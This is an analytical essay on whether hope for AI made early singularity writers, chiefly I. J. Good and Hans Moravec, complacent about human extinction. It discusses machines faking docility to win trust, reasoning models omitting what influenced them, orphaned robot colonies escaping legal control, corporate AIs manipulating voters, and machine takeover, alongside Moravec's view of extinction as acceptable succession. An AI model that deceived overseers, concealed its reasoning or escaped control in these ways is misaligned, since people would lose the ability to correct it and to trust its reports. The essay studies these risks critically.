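# Hope and fear of extinction in early writing on the singularity

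## The claim that hope for AI breeds complacency

Between 1959 and the early 2000s, a handful of scientists argued that machines would surpass human intelligence, possibly within their readers' lifetimes. They expected great benefits, including wealth, scientific discovery and, in some versions, an escape from death. They were also among the first to write that such machines might end the human race, and several made both forecasts in the same paper.

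Two ideas recur in early writing on the singularity. The intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that would follow if machines could design better machines than people can, since each generation could then build a more intelligent one. The Singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence appears and people can no longer forecast what will happen.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s and thought human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to displace humanity and thought of them as its children. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and wrote science fiction, named the Singularity. Hugo de Garis,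 an Australian researcher, kept trying to build artificial brains even though he predicted that a war over godlike machines would kill billions of people.

These four fit poorly with a common suspicion about enthusiasts, that hoping for AI's benefits makes a person take its dangers less seriously. This report calls that suspicion the complacency claim. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, voiced it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He had read an advance copy of a book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil foresaw near-immortality through merging with machines, and he felt sure that Kurzweil was "understating the probability of a bad outcome along this path". In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a related charge against a whole movement. They trace the drive to build human-level AI to a family of utopian ideologies, and argue that researchers pursue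 it without seriously asking whether anyone should. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and colleagues also warned of complacency in *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), but they complained that experts were doing too little about such a large danger, and did not blame hope for it.

### Complacency in belief, in value and in conduct

Joy objected to a probability, and Hawking and his co-authors to a lack of effort. A person can have one of these failings without the other. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be gives a rough idea of how much effort the disaster deserves. Hope could lower a person's estimate of either number, or it could leave both estimates unchanged and stop the person from acting on them.

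Suppose a couple have fallen in love with a house beside a river. If they persuade themselves that the river hardly ever floods, they show complacency in belief, which is giving a bad outcome too low a probability because one wants the good one. If they accept that floods will come but decide that a ruined ground floor is a small thing next to the view, they show complacency in value, which is judging the bad outcome less bad because one wants what comes with it. If they grant that a flood is likely and would bankrupt them, but buy the house and never get round to insuring it, they show complacency in conduct, which is admitting the danger in full and still doing little to avoid it.

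A text counts against complacency in belief only if its author plainly wants superhuman machines and still gives extinction a substantial probability, preferably as a number. A high estimate refutes the idea that hope hides the danger, but hope may still have lowered the estimate. Someone who writes "fifty per cent" might have written "eighty" had he wanted the machines less, and nobody knows the true figure to compare.

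It is harder to tell from a text whether hope has distorted an author's values. To show that it hasn't, he would have to treat human extinction as a full loss, not as an acceptable trade for what he hopes AI will bring. But an author who does find the trade acceptable may have been persuaded by argument rather than by his wishes, since someone can believe that humanity's heirs need not be biological without being fond of robots. It would help to know whether he is equally calm about an extinction that brings nothing he wants, such as an asteroid strike.

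A writer's biography matters more than the text for judging his conduct. It can show whether he worked on controlling the machines, changed or stopped his own research, or pressed other people to do so. Publishing a warning is also an act, though it demands fairly little of someone who keeps building the machines.

### Liking a technology and judging its risks

The best experimental support for the complacency claim comes from studies of how people rate hazards. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together, if they are related at all, because societies tolerate dangerous activities that are useful and tend to ban those that are not. But Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk* that people who judged an activity high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa, on two different measures of the relationship.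 These judgments followed people's overall evaluation of the activity, so those who liked it saw little risk in it and much benefit.

People might produce that result by reasoning, if they work out a net balance of good and bad and then report it as both the risk and the benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to rule out this explanation. They proposed that people use an affect heuristic, deriving both judgments from a single overall feeling about a thing, so that what they like seems safer. If this is right, the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit should strengthen when people have no time to reason.

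In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 technologies and activities, from bicycles to pesticides, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown. For each item, the researchers computed the correlation between the two ratings across people. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who saw more benefit always saw proportionately less risk, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was −0.37 with the countdown and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. When the researchers instead correlated each person's ratings across 21 of the items, the figures were −0.45 with the countdown and −0.33 without it, a smaller gap that only bordered on statistical significance.

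The students who could take their time are the better comparison for authors who spent decades on one subject. Among them, the link almost disappeared on the first measure, but a fair amount of it remained on the second.

The second experiment comes closer to the complacency claim because it tested the effect of one-sided information. Finucane and colleagues asked undergraduates at the University of Oregon (213 by one count in the paper, 219 by another) to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read short passages that described only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits, and rated the technologies again. After a passage on the good safety record of nuclear power, its average judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Its average judged benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage contained no argument for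 any benefit. Individual students followed this pattern much less consistently. The passages shifted the intended rating in only half of 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved opposite to the prediction 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and a stricter analysis, and the results mostly held up. People who read only about a technology's benefits lowered their rating of its risk by an average of 0.62 points out of ten, a small-scale version of the effect that the complacency claim describes. People who read only about its risks lowered their rating of its benefit by 1.01 points. Contrary to prediction, learning that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem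 riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feeling causes these changes. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

So praise for a technology does make it look somewhat safer to the average reader, but applying this to Good or Vinge takes some care. A rating of how "risky" something is combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so the experiments cannot separate what people believe from what they value. They also did not measure behavior, and they used gas and food preservatives, which few people both long for and dread. Finucane and colleagues describe the feeling people consult as a pool of positive and negative associations. It isn't clear that the theory predicts a low estimate of risk for someone who has many of both.

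### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

The complacency claim also rests on the idea that wanting a particular outcome makes it seem more probable. Most people think this is obvious, and some figures seem to prove it. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that Roosevelt would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, explain why such figures are weak evidence that desire causes expectation. The same fact about a candidate can lead a voter both to like him and to expect him to win, and some voters come to like a candidate because he seems likely to win. To show causation, an experimenter has to vary the desire and hold everything else fixed. Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 research reports that did this for outcomes beyond the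 participants' control.

Most of these used games of chance. In the classic 1951 version, children learned what share of the cards in a pack were pictures before drawing from it. When one card in ten was a picture, nearly half of the children said they expected to draw one if it won them a point, but none did if it lost them a point. Adults showed the same tendency much more weakly. Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it.

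When experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence, however, the effect vanished. Across nine samples the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and half of the individual results pointed toward pessimism. Players could say "I'll draw a picture" and still know the chance was one in ten. For more realistic events, such as darts matches and trivia contests, wanting an outcome did raise people's estimates of its probability, by 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. That figure comes from five experiments with inconsistent results.

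Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, suggest that people are often realistic about likelihood, but that when they have to guess an outcome, they guess the one they want. In a later experiment, reported in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues assigned each of 269 students a basketball team by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if it won. The students then watched a video of a close game, which stopped with ten seconds left. When asked which team would win, 75.4% named their own, but only 48.9% did when asked which team was more likely to win, even though both questions offered the same two answers.

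When a futurist writes "we will become immortal," the prediction may be a poor guide to the odds they would give if asked, because wishful thinking easily distorts predictions. Any odds they do state are better evidence of what they believe.

*Not by desire alone*, a later paper on the same bias, holds that newer demonstrations have eased the doubts that the 2007 review raised. The most substantial recent evidence comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, in which Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to identify patterns on a screen, knowing that one type of pattern might bring an electric shock or cost them money. Their answers could not change that, so they did best to answer accurately. They nevertheless recognised the threatening patterns less often. In one experiment, with an £8 bonus at stake, they got 60.3%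 of loss patterns right, against 71.2% in trials where no loss was possible. The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous.

In the last of the five experiments, 600 people did the task with the money framed as either a loss or a gain. They showed wishful thinking when it was framed as a loss, but leaned slightly toward pessimism when it was framed as a gain. Applying a result about patterns on a screen to AI is a big stretch. If it does apply, the complacency claim is wrong about which emotion is responsible. People would play down extinction because the thought frightens them, and wanting the benefits of AI would have little to do with it.

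Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem. Krizan and Windschitl note that people are less able to fool themselves when they know they will find out whether they were right. In the card experiments, participants see the card within seconds, but a forecast about superhuman machines may go unchecked for its author's whole life, and the evidence behind it is highly ambiguous.

### Hope and optimism

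The complacency claim is appealing largely because it treats hope and optimism as the same thing. Hoping for an outcome means wanting it and thinking it possible, while being optimistic about it means thinking it likely. The basketball experiment shows the difference. The white team was a point behind when the video stopped, and 68.9% of the students who were assigned that team and asked about likelihood said the other team was more likely to win, though each of them would still have liked the candy bar. Party supporters are also often gloomy about their own party's chances, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

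Hope can even make people more vigilant. Someone who believes that machines could bring an immense good has more to lose from a catastrophe than someone who expects little from them, because that good would be lost too. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that people mistake their own arousal for a sign of likelihood and so overestimate the chances of both good and bad outcomes. An excited writer would then become both more hopeful and more frightened. That would fit these four authors well, but in 2016 de Molière and Harris could not replicate the earlier results, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect.

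Almost all of this research also leaves out people who can influence the result. Krizan and Windschitl excluded them on purpose, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is then right to expect better odds. Good, Moravec, Vinge and de Garis could all influence how AI turned out, to different degrees. Whether their hopes made them careful depends on how they acted on those hopes.

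## I. J. Good, 1959 to 1998: survival, provided the machine is docile

I. J. Good joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in May 1941. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing and then two others in turn, and he helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer for breaking German ciphers. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he told David Banks that he and Turing had played chess and Go at Bletchley and discussed whether machines could be intelligent.

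In 1951 Turing warned that a machine able to think might do it better than people, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Yorick Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). He thought people might keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but that the human species would still feel greatly humbled. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was less confident that people could switch a machine off in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that it may act so fast that people find out what it is doing too late to stop it, so they should make sure in advance that they have given it the purpose they really want.

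### Utopia or extermination

Good wrote about the dangers of intelligent machines a year before Wiener's article appeared. IBM had hired him as a consultant for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. In his report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow, people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. This would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". The important thing, he added, would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

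Good names extermination as one of two possible outcomes, so he hardly seems to be hiding the danger from himself. He also doesn't suggest that the machines' achievements would make up for it. But he gives no probability, and his whole remedy takes up eight words. It is much the same as Wiener's, in that people choose the machines' aims beforehand and the outcome then depends on the machines.

### One oracle for the United Nations

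Three years later Good was more cheerful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter in a collection he edited, he argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could have a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

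In this chapter, Good foresaw overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots, but he did not use the word "extermination". He expected the machines, "properly 'motivated'", to offer sensible political and economic advice on both problems. He also worried that rival machines would come into conflict, so he wanted a single oracle to be placed, sooner or later, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines could meet at a summit conference, where they would presumably decide to merge.

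Good said some people might object that nobody can properly motivate a machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. This answers the objection that a machine can't have an aim. But his example is a weapon, and his reply doesn't show that the machine would have the right aim.

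Good also considered a selfish machine, but only because it might refuse to design a better machine to replace itself. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He did not ask what else a selfish machine might do once it had grown. If hope ever made Good less alert to danger, it was probably here, where he treated selfishness as an obstacle to progress when it should have alarmed him. The chapter is partly a joke, though, and it contains the only institution he proposed in any of these texts for controlling the machines.

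### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 (the month of the Cuban missile crisis) and January 1963. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph of what follows. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store memories and meanings, which Good hoped would help engineers build the machine.

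Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except writing poetry would not qualify. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good says there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

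The argument does not show that anyone can build the first such machine. Good dealt with that separately, in reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop at that level, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a man could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

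The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the reasoning more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010), dividing it into three premises: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, AI of greater than human intelligence will follow soon afterwards, and AI far beyond that will follow soon after that. Chalmers attaches a condition to each, because a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop the process. Good's "unquestionably" leaves no room for these obstacles, or for the possibility that the improvements get smaller. If each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the one before, the improvements could go on forever without adding up to more than twice the first one.

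These gaps affect how far the explosion would go. The danger depends less on them, because it arises once the machine is much more capable than the people in charge of it, even if it never builds a successor.

### The circle in the docility clause

Good's proviso about docility is odd because it relies on a docile machine to tell people how to keep it under control, without explaining how to make a machine docile. People would therefore need a machine that was already under control to learn how to control it.

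A charitable reading makes the condition less circular. The word "keep" suggests that people have control to begin with. Good expected them to teach the first machine much as they would teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement, and a machine taught this way might still be cooperative when it overtook its teachers. Nobody would know whether it would stay that way, so that would be a good time to ask how to control it if it stopped cooperating. On this reading the machine has to be docile only for a while, because its advice would let people keep it under control afterwards.

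But people would have to recognise that the machine was docile, and Good's own work in statistics suggests how hard this could be. He told Banks that his lifelong obsession was the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A docile machine would produce a sensible-looking plan for its own control, but so would a disobedient one trying to gain people's trust. If both are certain to do so, the Bayes factor is 1 and the plan is no evidence of docility. If a disobedient machine would reveal its disobedience one time in ten, a plan that reveals none has a Bayes factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Turing measured weights of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, and regarded one deciban as about the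 smallest weight that human intuition can notice. This plan would be worth less than half a deciban, so someone who had put the chance of docility at 50% should raise it to only 53%.

People could also check the machine's plan instead of relying on its character. Checking is often easier than inventing, as with mathematical proofs, and if people could check every step, they wouldn't need the machine to be docile. But by Good's definition, the machine far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, including devising plans with flaws that they will miss. Good also did not expect to understand such machines fully. In a note to his 1962 chapter, he observed that people tend to credit a machine with judgment when its designers don't fully understand the logic of its decision, and that reinforcement is liable to produce such decisions.

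The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to make superhuman AI safe, warns in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that a weak AI could better achieve almost any goal by faking benevolence until it was powerful, which would make it very hard to test for safety. Hugo de Garis later rejected docility as a realistic hope. Wilks disagrees with such pessimism. He points out that most religions have worshipped the creator of humanity without assuming anything in particular about how intelligent the creator is, so a superintelligent machine might come to admire humanity in the same way.

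Wilks is right that hostility needs an explanation too. But believers usually think that their creator is more powerful than they are and may reward or punish them, whereas the machine would have overtaken its creators. Even sincere admiration would not amount to docility, because a machine could be very fond of people and still decide that they should not be in charge.

### What an ultraintelligent machine is worth

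Good thought the machine would be expensive, so he tried to estimate its worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100,000 million. Good called this amount, £10^11, one keynes, and suggested that it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, or £10^17.

He was less hopeful about the budget. Simulating all of a human being's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, which at the exchange rate of the time was less than a three-hundredth of that sum. He joked that even a millikeynes might be hard to raise without first building the machine. But the prize was so large that a tiny chance of success would justify the expense. If failure loses only the money, the project breaks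 even when the chance of success equals the cost divided by the value. A thousandth of a keynes divided by a million keynes is one in a billion.

Good knew that failure might do far more harm than losing the money. When he says that the machine is worth far more than Keynes, he adds that "the sign is uncertain". He bases the megakeynes estimate on the machine giving humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and then mentions "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". But his calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the machine's value is negative.

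The possible loss can be added to Good's calculation. Let V be the gain if the machine is docile, L the loss if it isn't, and p the probability that it is docile. Ignoring the construction cost, which is negligible beside V, the expected value of building the machine is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(V + L), which is about 9% if the loss is a tenth of the gain and 91% if it is ten times the gain. Good valued the machine so highly mainly because it would help the human race survive, so it seems fair to treat the loss of the human race as about equal to the gain. The machine is then worth building only if the probability that it is docile is greater than one in two, rather than one in a billion.

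However, this calculation assumes that humanity would be fine without the machine, and Good denies this in his first sentence. Let s be the probability that humanity survives if nobody builds it. For simplicity, suppose that a docile machine would guarantee survival, that any other machine would end it, and that nothing else matters. Building the machine then improves humanity's chances whenever p is greater than s. If people had only a 10% chance of surviving the nuclear age unaided, building a machine with a 20% chance of being docile would double their chance of survival, even though it would probably kill everyone.

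So Good's opening sentence and his docility clause are consistent, because someone can believe that the machine is very dangerous and that humanity needs it anyway, if he is gloomy enough about humanity's chances without it. Good had reasons for gloom. He told Banks he had entered government service after the war partly because the Cold War was heating up, and he stayed in intelligence and defence work into the 1960s. In the paper, though, he moves straight from the opening sentence to the design of brains, and he doesn't estimate p or s. On the machine's value, he says only that machines might solve the problems that "microbes and men" have created, along with the social problems that the machines will create themselves.

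Good's claim that the machine should be built "early" needs a separate argument, because people could use a delay to work on making it docile. Suppose that each year without the machine carries a 1% risk of some other catastrophe, and that a machine built today would have a 50% chance of being docile. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if the extra work raises that chance by more than about half a percentage point. Good may have thought that the yearly risk in 1962 was much higher than 1%, or that nobody could make progress on docility without a machine to ask. Either belief would justify haste, but he didn't state either one.

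This makes Good an awkward case for the complacency claim. He hoped for a great deal from the machine, but he wanted it soon largely out of fear, since he thought people would not survive without it. In 1965 he also showed little sign of complacency about value. He counted human redundancy as a minus, and even worried whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle one when it became obsolete. He wrote that his remarks about such machines might seem fanciful to some readers but seemed "very real and urgent" to him.

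Complacency in Good's beliefs is harder to rule out. He was willing to put numbers on most things. A friend told James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that Good raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1 late in life. In the 1965 paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. But he never gave a probability that such a machine would destroy humanity, and an uncertain sign could mean 5% or 50%.

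The record is weakest on what Good did about docility. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" is more than fifty pages long, and none of its sections is about control. Good wrote over 900 papers by the IEEE Computer Society's count, mostly on statistics and related subjects. He is not known for any research on making machines docile, though there was no such field for him to join and no machine that needed it.

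### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. He recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings", and he expected international competition to make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

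This passage is known only because of Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who went to Virginia after Good's death in 2009 to research a book about the dangers of AI. By his account, nobody read the biography aloud at the award ceremony, and probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, knew it existed. Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and she later found the document among Good's papers.

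There is little reason to doubt that the note is genuine. Pendleton remembered the change of mind before producing the evidence for it, and the joking tone is very like Good's. Good also quotes his old line that man will probably construct the "deus ex machina in his own image". But the note is a few sentences in a biographical sketch, written by a man in his eighties, and it gives one reason without arguing for it. "Suspects" is also a cautious word for a statistician to choose. Good doesn't seem to have pressed the correction on anyone. Virginia Tech, his own university, kept "survival" in the first sentence when it reissued the opening pages of the 1965 paper as a technical report in 2005, but this is weak evidence because reprints normally keep the original wording and Good may not have been involved.

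Good changed the word because by 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to drive people to their destruction. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and agreeing to become one. He had apparently lost confidence in international politics, but he wrote nothing in the note about whether docility was technically harder than he used to think.

People who believe the complacency claim could cite this change of mind as evidence. Good mentioned extinction briefly while he was hopeful, and when he stressed it his hope seems to have gone. The affect heuristic would predict that pattern, because it holds that people who come to like a technology less also judge it riskier. But the end of the Cold War could also explain the change. If humanity had become more likely to survive without the machine, the machine had to be safer than before to be worth building,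 and even someone with no feelings about it should have become less keen. Good's mention of the Cold War fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and Barrat's find is too slight to support a theory of how Good's emotions affected his forecasts. The find does show that Good could give up a hopeful view he had held in print for over thirty years.

### Quoting Good without the clause

Barrat had always thought of Good as an optimist, like Ray Kurzweil. Many readers must have had the same impression, because writers who quote the famous paragraph often leave out the condition at the end. Chalmers stops at "need ever make" and puts a full stop where Good had a comma. The version of MIRI's FAQ discussed above does the same. A web page of quotations from Good includes the sentence about survival and two statements that the machine will be the last invention, but nothing about docility.

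In the two most prominent cases, Chalmers and MIRI left out the clause because they were quoting Good for the intelligence explosion, and his argument for that is complete without it. Neither was avoiding the danger. Chalmers goes on to list "an end to the human race" among the potential dangers, and most of MIRI's work is about preventing that. Vernor Vinge, who thought Good had not followed the idea through to its most disturbing consequences, kept the clause when he quoted the paragraph in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

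Good himself was the first to drop the condition that the machine be docile. In the conclusions of the 1965 paper he repeats that the machine "will be the last invention that man need make", but this time he gives the intelligence explosion as the reason and attaches no condition. The omission suggests that docility was not at the front of his mind, because someone who doubted that the machine would be docile would probably have repeated the condition. He may, however, have thought that one mention was enough.

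### Asking AI to align AI

Good's clause has since become a research plan. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and some developers want AI systems to do much of it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed building an automated researcher about as capable as a human, running it on vast computing power, and using it to align systems far more intelligent than people. They said OpenAI would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. Both men left in 2024 and the company disbanded their team, but the idea of automating alignment research survived.

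The plan improves on Good's in one important way. Good proposed to take advice from a machine that had already far surpassed human intelligence. Leike and Sutskever wanted to start with one at about the human level, while people could still check much of its work, and to move up from there. People would then extend their trust gradually rather than all at once, but at each step they would still have to trust the system, including to report truthfully on what it has done and why.

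Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested a small part of this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave AI models multiple-choice questions, added hints about the answer, and looked at cases in which a hint had evidently changed the model's choice. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could count how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now well out of date, and they did answer the questions as asked, even though their explanations were incomplete. But Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to *tell* people how to keep it under control, and a machine can obey instructions without fully explaining what it does.

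## Hans Moravec, 1978 to 1999: extinction accepted as succession

In 1998, the year Good suggested changing "survival" to "extinction", an interviewer asked Hans Moravec whether humanity would have failed if robots displaced it from existence (Robot Books, *Interview with Hans Moravec*, 1998). Moravec answered that producing artificial offspring who far surpassed people would be "the grandest success possible". By his standards, people would fail only if they chose to stay as they are.

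Good and Moravec expected much the same event, the replacement of humanity by machines, but Good counted it as a loss. Moravec believed in succession, the view that the machines would be humanity's heirs and that the replacement therefore need not be a loss.

Moravec reached this view knowing how limited the robots of his day were. He spent most of the 1970s teaching one to find its way across a room. He told Charles Platt for *Superhumanism* (1995), a profile in *Wired*, that by 1979 the robot got there three times out of four, but took five hours to travel 90 feet.

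### The same ending at a later date

The robot's slowness convinced Moravec that AI researchers needed far more computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations on a million-point image every second. The standard computer in AI research took at least 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

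Moravec then predicted that machines would cost less than people to produce and maintain, thrive in space, and be able to redesign themselves. Space colonies with more machines and fewer people would therefore grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. Making the machines benevolent would not prevent this. The universe would pass to a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes", which he thought "may not be as bad as it sounds".

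Ten years later, in *Mind Children* (1988), he presented this as a change in how evolution works. Culture had always needed human bodies to carry it, and intelligent machines would free it from them. He forecast a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (excerpted on organism.earth), but insisted that this was "not oblivion".

Moravec kept changing his dates. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, which introduces his second book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec (1998) recalls that in 1988 he had promised humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer in forty years. He now promises it from a $1,000 computer, again in forty years.

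The more important change was that, over twenty years, Moravec came to expect humanity to last longer and live more comfortably before the extinction he still predicted. The 1978 essay has no plan for controlling the machines or for supporting the people they put out of work. By the time of *The Age of Robots* (1993), which contains material he later used in *Robot*, he had proposals for taxes, laws and policing. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which would protect and support people "for a while", from the "wild" ones to whom he thinks the future belongs.

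### Four generations of robots and a pension from birth

The scenario starts with "universal" robots, which can do many different jobs by running different programs. In the version Platt heard, the first generation arrives around 2010 and can clean a bathroom or help to repair a car, but it can't learn. The second, around 2020, learns from its successes and failures through internal signals of reward and punishment. The third, around 2030, simulates a task before attempting it. By about 2040 a fourth generation can also reason, and robots do every job at least as well as people. Moravec compared the four generations to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human.

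When robots do all the work, nobody earns a wage, so nobody can buy what the robots make. Moravec wanted governments to tax the automated companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He called the result the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Only humans would vote, and their main job as voters would be to protect their benefits.

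They would do this partly by writing laws into the machines. Moravec imagined that each company's mind would have one part that makes plans and a much simpler part that determines which outcomes the company wants. Legislators would put all of corporate law into the simpler part, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A company built this way would not want to cheat, though it might interpret the law creatively. If a company went wrong anyway, the law would oblige the others to suppress it, by force if necessary, and antitrust rules would split up any company that grew too large.

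This proposal is much more detailed than Good's hope that the machine would be docile, but Moravec also described something that could undo it. Companies would survive by pleasing customers, so they would build ever better models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the taxes and laws. A company that can steer what people buy can probably steer how they vote, and it could do so without breaking any law they had thought to write.

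### The company that fails

Moravec expected companies to move their more dangerous research into space, where energy is plentiful and regulation is light. A small colony of robots on an asteroid could build everything else it needed, including more robots. As long as the parent company on Earth obeyed the law, so would its colony. But if the parent went bankrupt, the colony would carry on with nobody in charge, and the result, Moravec told Platt, would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

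Moravec wrote that orphaned machines beyond Earth would rarely meet a situation to which their built-in laws applied, and that the laws would matter less as the machines altered themselves. Former humans would join them, having given up their legal rights and their place on Earth for the freedom to become machines. All would compete for matter and energy, and those who fell behind would probably be eaten. The winners would shrink their parts and turn matter into computing machinery, in a sphere that spread toward Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

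Bankruptcy is an odd weak point for a system with such strict laws. Moravec's companies would willingly shut down rather than break the law, so legislators could order any colony orphaned by a bankruptcy to shut itself down or pass to a new owner. But the order would have to work every time. If a thousand colonies each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 63%.

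Moravec had even less reason to call the takeover painless. Platt explains that the machines would be so far ahead that people wouldn't know what had hit them. But superior intelligence might make a quick death possible without making it likely. People are far more intelligent than the animals they have driven to extinction, yet many of those species dwindled slowly as farms and cities took over their habitats. Two years before the interview, Moravec had written that being eaten might be "routine" for humans who stayed too long on Earth.

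Platt reports that Moravec considered his projection "at least 50 percent probable". This is the only probability Moravec gives in any of these texts, and it isn't clear what it covers. Platt mentions it while discussing unemployment, and Moravec's evidence is that joblessness in Europe had reached about 15%. He may have meant only that robots would take people's jobs. If he meant the whole story, including the end of biological humanity, he was very confident, because a chain of five events has a 50% chance only if each has, on average, about an 87% chance once the previous ones have happened.

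### Children, tunes and resurrection

Moravec was calm about all this largely because he regarded the robots as humanity's children. He told Platt that they would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents usually die of causes unrelated to their children. In Moravec's scenario, the robots take over the planet while people are still living on it, and some of those people will have human children of their own. They could welcome the robots as descendants and still object to being killed by them.

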